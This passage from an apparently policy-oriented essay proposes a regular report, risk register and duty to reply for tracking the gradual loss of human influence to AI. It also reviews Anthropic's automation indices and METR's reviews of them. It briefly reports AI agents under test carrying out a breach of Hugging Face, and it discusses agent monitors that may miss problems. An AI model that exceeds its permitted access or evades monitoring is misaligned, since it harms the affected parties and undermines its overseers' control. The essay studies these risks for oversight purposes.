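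Ability also doesn't guarantee influence, because managers may discourage staff from overruling the system and the staff may rarely want to. The starting figure of 1,000 would be hard to establish too. The agency would have to test people regularly on real cases with the AI system switched off, since a count of training certificates would include people who had forgotten what they learned. The headcount has a single unit, an equation for projecting it and fairly predictable retirements, but it would still need accounts that someone outside the agency could check.

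### Series that AI companies publish

Some companies already publish figures on how much work is handed to AI. In February 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, began a series on how people use them. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported the company's finding that 57 per cent of use was augmentation, in which Claude works with a person, and 43 per cent was automation, in which it performs the task directly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, called the line between delegating and collaborating subtle. More than a third of the queries concerned computing and mathematics, so the split could change just because the mix of users changed.

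In a later edition, Anthropic (2026) added a measure of how much autonomy people give Claude, based on Claude's answers to questions about anonymised transcripts. For a study of coding, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified each session, and Anthropic compared the classifications with automatic records. It reports that more than 90 per cent of the sessions classified as writing or changing code did show code changes. This is a good check on the type of work in a session, but not on whether the person or the model made the important choices.

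The series closest to the hypothesis is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which covers the company's own research. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works fully autonomously). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work is at AL3 (AI collaborates) or above, and none is at AL5. Anthropic built the index from internal documents, including Slack messages.

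Two data points are a poor basis for projecting this rise. If the share started at 1 per cent and kept rising by the same number of points each month, it would reach 90 per cent in late 2027. If it kept multiplying at the same rate, it would get there about ten weeks after August 2026. An S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 90 per cent early in 2027. All three fit the data perfectly, and there is no equivalent of a population projection for choosing between them. Even the starting point is uncertain, because The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* gives it as 1 per cent in March.

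A company's ratings of its own work are also weak evidence of the level. Anthropic decides which work to count and how to apply the scale, and it may want to appear either advanced or cautious. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges two other problems, the lack of a standard method among AI companies and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI produced. If Claude helps to rate its own contribution, a new version could change the result even if the division of work stayed the same. Definitions also differ. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, defines the automation of AI research as any use of AI that speeds it up. By that definition, the figure for August would be well above 26 per cent.

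METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has shown how useful outside review can be. In May, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey cited in the report on the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall risk. The survey had a small sample and coarse, problematically framed questions, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

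METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the next edition. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and kept the right to remove such information from the published review. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the review's findings depended on it. The OBR also relies on the government it assesses for data, but it has a legal right to that data, while METR needs Anthropic's agreement.

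Self-reported figures may still be the only ones available. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. This argument suits Anthropic because it controls the evidence, but it is probably true. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to keep publishing the measurements and to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics, which would solve part of the problem.

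Some of the company's less prominent numbers may be better measures of human influence than the 26 per cent. Its monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people, or about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Another monitor blocks about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses problems, but the number of cases people review is at least a direct count of human attention.

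### The trouble with a single index

A single index of human influence would be as easy to report as debt, but it could hide a loss in one area behind gains in others. Suppose an index gives equal weight to the labour share, the share of content that people create and the number of officials able to work without AI, and sets each at 100 in the first year. If the first two rise to 115 and the third falls to 70, the index is still 100, even though the state has lost 30% of the officials who could take decisions back from AI.

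An average across systems would mislead most if Kulveit and colleagues are right, because they expect a loss of human influence in one system to cause losses in others. Debt can safely be added up because extra tax can pay for any kind of spending, but more human-made music cannot make up for fewer human decisions on benefit claims. Changing the weights would not help much, because no market price or accounting rule fixes how many officials are worth a point of the labour share, so the trend would depend largely on the weights chosen.

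Sienicki and Sienicki face the same problem in describing a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them. They write the gap as a subtraction but note that neither side has an agreed measure, so it is still only a way of organising questions. They add that a widening gap would not by itself prove that control was inadequate, since existing safeguards might still leave enough margin.

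Governments would also put pressure on whoever compiles an official index once they cared about their scores. The World Bank stopped publishing its *Doing Business* rankings in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for several countries, and outside investigators described pressure on staff to improve China's position. Scores on an index of human influence would be easier to inflate, since a ministry could have an official sign every decision its AI system made.

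## A regular report on human influence: baseline, register and duty to reply

There is no trustworthy single index of human influence, so a report on it would have to use several smaller series, each with its own projection. Nobody appears to have published such a report, but the OBR's yearly cycle is a template. The invented benefits agency described earlier can show how each part might work. It starts with 1,000 officials who can decide a claim without AI, and each year it loses a tenth of them and trains 40 more. It needs 700 such officials in case the AI system fails.

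### Unchanged practice

The counterpart of unchanged policy would be unchanged practice, meaning that organisations go on hiring, training and approving decisions as they do now. Unchanged practice, like an unchanged tax allowance, can mean several things. The agency might keep training 40 people a year. It might train a number equal to 4 per cent of its able staff, which is also 40 in the first year. Or, if it has been cutting two training places a year, it might continue to do so.

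| Meaning of unchanged practice | First year below 700 able staff | Able staff after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 trained every year | 7 | 473 |
| Training stays at 4 per cent of able staff | 6 | 290 |
| Training falls by two places every year | 6 | 249 |

The figures for year 20 differ by almost half, but the agency falls below its minimum at nearly the same time in all three cases. A report on human influence would therefore do better to look five or ten years ahead and lead with the date of the shortfall.

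A short horizon also limits the error from the least predictable input, the ability of AI systems. The complexity of the tasks they can do is doubling every four to seven months, according to a UN panel's findings in The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Over five years, doubling every seven months would multiply it by about 380, and doubling every four months by about 33,000. These figures are too far apart to average into a baseline. The baseline could instead assume that organisations use the AI systems they have already bought or announced, and leave faster or slower progress to the scenarios.

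### Scenarios

Policymakers can already use existing scenarios. *AI Preparedness*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, has five: progress slows, a few companies dominate the market, the United States and China race each other, countries cooperate, or AI systems automate their own improvement. CFG used them to choose twenty policy options for Europe. The British Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) in June. It had developed an earlier set in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025, a long delay in this field.

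An influence report would have to turn such stories into numbers. If a few companies dominated, for example, the agency and most other ministries might depend on the same supplier. The agency could then no longer count on borrowing staff from other ministries when its own system failed, so its minimum of 700 would have to rise.

### A month without the system

The stress test could assume that an AI supplier withdraws its system for a month. Suppose the agency receives 70,000 claims in that month and an able official can decide 100. In year 10, its 609 able officials would decide 60,900 claims and leave 9,100 people waiting. If lack of practice meant that each official decided 30 per cent fewer claims, about 27,400 people would wait, or two in five. A test based on headcount alone would therefore greatly underestimate the backlog.

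The only real evidence of this kind concerns companion apps. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute studied a Reddit community of people who use Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly number, according to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Many described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. People who post in such a forum are probably unusually attached to the product, so the result is weak evidence about other users and no evidence about organisations.

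A government can rehearse this test, which it could not do with a financial crisis. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions a proposal for "reliance drills" to monitor whether staff depend on AI too much. The agency could have officials redo closed cases without the AI system, so that no claimant had to wait. It could also leave the system running, plant wrong decisions in its output and count how many the officials caught. The second drill matters more if the worry is that people will stop questioning a system that works. Bengio and colleagues warn that people often delegate to AI because it is convenient, so making them work without it gives up some of the benefit.

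### Three sample register entries

The OBR rates the impact of a risk by its effect on debt. An influence register could instead rate impact by the time needed to put people back in charge, with under a year counted as low, one to five years as medium, and anything longer as high. This scale fits the distinction Sienicki and Sienicki draw between limited influence at one moment and a loss that nobody can realistically reverse.

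The wording of each entry also affects whether it has a clear owner. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that policies based on it will leave them out too. Similarly, "AI erodes the skills of officials" has no obvious owner, but rewording it as "the agency trains too few officials" makes the agency the obvious owner.

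The three entries below are examples. The first uses invented figures, and the other two use figures from the UK AI Security Institute. The ratings and owners are suggestions.

| | Benefit decisions | Payments by AI agents | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | The agency trains too few officials to decide claims without AI | Firms let AI agents move money without a person approving each payment | Companies sell companions on which people come to depend |
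| Evidence | 940 officials passed this year's test, down from 1,000 | Tools that can carry out transactions made up a growing share of new finance tools for AI agents between December 2024 and July 2025 | 33 per cent of British adults used AI for emotional or social purposes in a year, 4 per cent daily |
| Likelihood | High: below 700 in year 7 | Already happening, scale unknown | Unknown |
| Impact | Medium: up to five years to retrain | Low while firms still have staff who can approve payments | Unknown |
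| Owner | The agency's chief executive | The head of the financial regulator | No obvious owner; the health secretary, for want of a better one |
| Next step | Train 26 more people a year | Require firms to report how many payments nobody approved | Repeat the survey every year with the same questions |

The second entry looks the most precise but has the weakest evidence. The institute classified more than 1,000 publicly listed tools by how much freedom they give an AI agent, but it did not check whether they worked as their publishers claimed or how often anyone used them. The third entry comes from a single survey of 2,028 people. Such a risk would get a low rating in a fiscal register because it adds nothing measurable to debt, but its rating in an influence register should be left blank.

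### A reply and a hearing

Outside fiscal policy, British ministers already have a duty to reply under the Climate Change Act 2008. They must reply by 15 October each year to the progress report of the independent Climate Change Committee. The 2025 reply came out that October as part of a wider emissions plan, according to HM Treasury. The committee may recommend policies, which the law forbids the Office for Budget Responsibility to do. An influence watchdog could do something in between by publishing the size of the gap, such as 26 more trainees a year, and leaving ministers to decide whether and how to close it.

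The 2015 version of the Charter for Budget Responsibility gave the government a year to respond, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Office for Budget Responsibility*. A year would be too long here, because the agency might replace the AI systems before the reply came. Eight weeks is possible, since the Treasury took that long to answer the Lords committee in 2026. If the watchdog published in early March, ministers would reply by early May, and a committee could question the owners of the worst entries before the summer recess.

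The reply should begin by listing what the government promised last time and whether it kept each promise. It should then answer each entry in the register, with a date and a name for each action. An owner who rejects an entry should explain why in the reply. The next edition would then report what happened to the numbers.

### What exists in 2025 and 2026

The table covers the main existing reports, including the OBR's.

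| Report or law | Does it cover slow social change? | Must anyone reply? |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Partly, in chapters on jobs and human autonomy | No |
| UN scientific panel's preliminary report | Partly, as one of several subjects | No, though governments discuss it |
| UK AI Security Institute's trends report | Little; mostly hazards of particular models | No |
| California and New York laws on AI developers | No; only catastrophic risks from particular models | No |
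| OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* | Yes, but only through its effect on the public finances | Yes, the Treasury |

More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The 2026 edition narrows its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops subjects such as bias and privacy. It keeps a chapter on human autonomy, which comes closest to disempowerment. The chapter says that small losses of individual autonomy could build up across economic, political and social systems until they crossed a threshold, but calls this highly speculative and says that methods to detect or measure it are lacking. The report makes no policy recommendations, so a government would have little to reply to.

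The UN panel has a wider remit. Its 40 members reported in July 2026 on seven subjects, including the economy, human rights, information and democracy, according to the UN. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* quotes the panel's warning of a "gradual erosion of information integrity" and says a fuller report will follow in 2027. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes another warning, that AI could shift wealth from labour to capital. These are the kind of slow changes a regular report would track, but neither article mentions a data series that a later edition could update.

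The panel includes a finding only if it has broad scientific consensus, its co-chair Maria Ressa said in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This rule protects the panel's credibility, but scientists usually agree on a slow trend only when it is well advanced. UNRIC's *AI explained* describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory, and no government has to reply to the panel.

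The AI Security Institute concentrates on what models can do, for example in biology or hacking. It covers social effects only where they are closely tied to progress in AI capabilities, and leaves out more diffuse economic effects. It plans regular editions of its report, so its survey of emotional use would become a series if it asked the same questions again.

American state laws require more of companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. California does not require an outside audit, although developers must describe how they use outside assessors. Its law defines a catastrophic risk as one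 that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. People could lose influence gradually without any such incident. Bengio and colleagues consider reporting laws of this kind too new to judge.

New York has one rule that bears on social change. Since March 2025, employers who give notice of mass layoffs have had to state whether automation was a cause, but the notices don't cover jobs that companies never fill.

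### Proposals for a new body

The nearest proposal to an influence watchdog comes from Policy Exchange, a British think tank. In *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*, de Minckwitz (2025) argued that existing political and bureaucratic structures did not match the speed and scale of technological change. His report called for an Office for Superintelligence that would work like the OBR, according to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*. The office would advise public bodies and audit the government's preparedness. A ministry that had adopted AI quickly but lost its own experts in the process might score well in such an audit, so the audit could miss the loss of human influence.

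The report won support from both main parties. One endorser, the Labour MP Kanishka Narayan, had become minister for AI by February 2026, but the government does not appear to have set up the office.

CFG's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, written with RAND Europe and several universities, recommends that the president of the European Commission request a preparedness report with the authority of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the EU's economy. That would be a single report, with no later edition in which to check its warnings.

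Members of Parliament have also tried to give the job to the OBR. In September 2025 a Treasury minister, asked about commissioning an AI impact assessment, replied that the OBR had discretion over its own publications (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Ministers gave much the same answer to a second question four days later, according to that question's Parallel Parliament page. The OBR published a box on AI the next summer, but its legal duty is to report on the public finances, so it could not easily go beyond tax and spending.

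No published proposal seems to give any body the task of reporting regularly on whether people keep their influence.

### Nobody lends money against human influence

*The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026), a submission from the Resolution Foundation think tank, cites evidence suggesting that an independent fiscal institution helps to reduce a government's borrowing costs. Investors can therefore charge a government less interest if it takes its watchdog seriously than if it does not. Debt interest is a large expense, accounting for £1 in every £10 the public sector spends, according to HM Treasury.

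Financial pressure mostly works against human influence. An agency saves on wages when it lets its capable staff dwindle, and investors may reward a company that replaces its workers with AI. Insurers might charge more to cover an organisation that could not work without its AI supplier, but only because an outage would be expensive. They would have no reason to care who made its decisions on an ordinary day. Trade unions would care, but mainly about their members' jobs.

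Courts may be the best substitute. English judges can already quash an official decision if the person with legal power to make it did not exercise their own judgement. A few such rulings would give a department a strong reason to keep people who understood its cases. But a court acts only when someone brings a legal challenge, and a person who has been awarded a benefit has little reason to object that a machine made the decision.

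### Finding an owner

The finance ministry is responsible for debt. It sets taxes, controls spending and has to borrow the difference. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that humanity as a whole has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed way of correcting its course. The problem is easier for a single country, which has a government, but no existing ministry is a natural choice to oversee human influence. A technology ministry is usually responsible for promoting AI, and the Treasury gains from every post that AI replaces. The least bad arrangement is probably to make each department answer for its own entries and the prime minister's office for the register as a whole, though that office has many other responsibilities.

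Much of the power also lies abroad. Most countries lack the technical expertise to assess the most advanced models, according to the UN panel. Their officials would be responsible for a register entry about a foreign supplier whose system they could not inspect or change. When the panel's preliminary report came out in July, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned that governments and their citizens would lose influence over the result if the technology kept developing before countries had agreed common rules (UN, 2026).

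Much of the data the watchdog needed would belong to private companies, many of them foreign. The watchdog would need a legal right to that data, like the OBR's right to government data, and the companies would resist this.

### Whether a yearly report is too slow

Fiscal watchdogs had decades to warn about ageing. But at the rate of AI progress the UN panel gives, the complexity of the tasks AI can do would grow three- to eightfold between yearly editions, so a chapter on what AI agents can do would be out of date before the hearing.

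The agency's able staff fall by 6 per cent in the first year, which a yearly count would catch in good time, but some series change faster. The sharpest rise in finance tools with greater autonomy came between June and July 2025, and the AI Security Institute reported it in December. Tools of that kind need monthly counts, which a small team could collect automatically, with a short note whenever a count jumped.

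The UN panel has shown that an expert body can publish between its main editions. On 21 September 2026 it released a brief on a breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, about ten weeks after AI agents that OpenAI was testing had carried it out. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the brief as an advance unedited version. Ten weeks was quick for 40 scientists from many countries, but they were responding to a dramatic event, and the retirement of 60 officials would not prompt an emergency meeting.

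### An automatic rule on a disputed measure

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a score for human agency that runs from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). They say that setting the score involves value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. If a law restricted AI whenever the score fell below a threshold such as 0.6, whoever set the score would decide when the restrictions applied, and each new government would want to choose that person. The threshold would also be a guess, since *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* lists the search for such tipping points as a research priority.

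A narrow rule is more realistic. For example, if fewer than 700 officials passed the yearly test, the law could forbid the agency to use AI on new kinds of claim until 700 did. The expansion would then stop unless somebody acted, whereas under a rule that only required a report, it would continue. In the example, the rule would take effect in year 7, when 687 officials passed. The agency could get back to 700 by training 82 people the next year, and stay there by training 70 a year.

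The agency would be tempted to make the test easier, so an outside examiner would have to set it. The rule would be harder to keep if claims rose sharply and the minister had to choose between long queues and suspending it. German governments overrode their pension formula when it became painful to follow, and a minister would probably do the same here. The suspension would still be a public decision that a committee could ask about.

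### Repeated warnings

Ressa said that, after the UN panel's report, the world "can no longer say we did not know". Fiscal history gives little reason to think that knowing will be enough. Congress cut taxes in 2001 and 2025 knowing what the CBO projected, and the OBR has projected debt at around 300 per cent of GDP in several editions of its report without causing much alarm. It is hard to say whether repetition dulled attention, because politicians also ignored the early warnings.

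A watchdog can still make each edition worth reading by leading with what has changed since the last one, closing entries that no longer matter, and putting any entry its owner has ignored for two years on the agenda of the hearing. If an earlier warning led the agency to train more people, the next edition should say so, because otherwise readers would see only that the predicted shortage never came.

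### Publishing imperfect figures early

The case for starting early is strong because some of the evidence is disappearing. Officials who decided claims before the AI system arrived are the best guide to what people can do unaided, and after seven years fewer than half of the original 1,000 would still be at the agency. Better methods introduced later could not recover that baseline. The OBR's record also supports starting early. It used age profiles from the mid-2000s until 2026 and has rearranged its register since 2017, yet its readers still had a series to compare.

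A critic would reply that a poor figure can be worse than none. A minister could quote 940 able officials as proof that people were in control, although all 940 might approve whatever the system suggested. A register also looks more complete than it is. The OBR's first one omitted pandemics, and an influence register would likewise miss losses that nobody had thought to count. Since Bengio and colleagues found no method for measuring the combined effect, ten series could hold steady while people's overall influence declined.

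This objection applies most strongly to a headline score and least to a few modest data series with their gaps marked. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable either. An influence report could likewise avoid treating any blank rating in its register as evidence of low risk. Its first edition could be small, with a test of officials in a few agencies, a monthly count of finance tools and a repeat of the survey on AI companions. The test would be the hardest to arrange, because managers would have to take officials off live cases and might not like the results.
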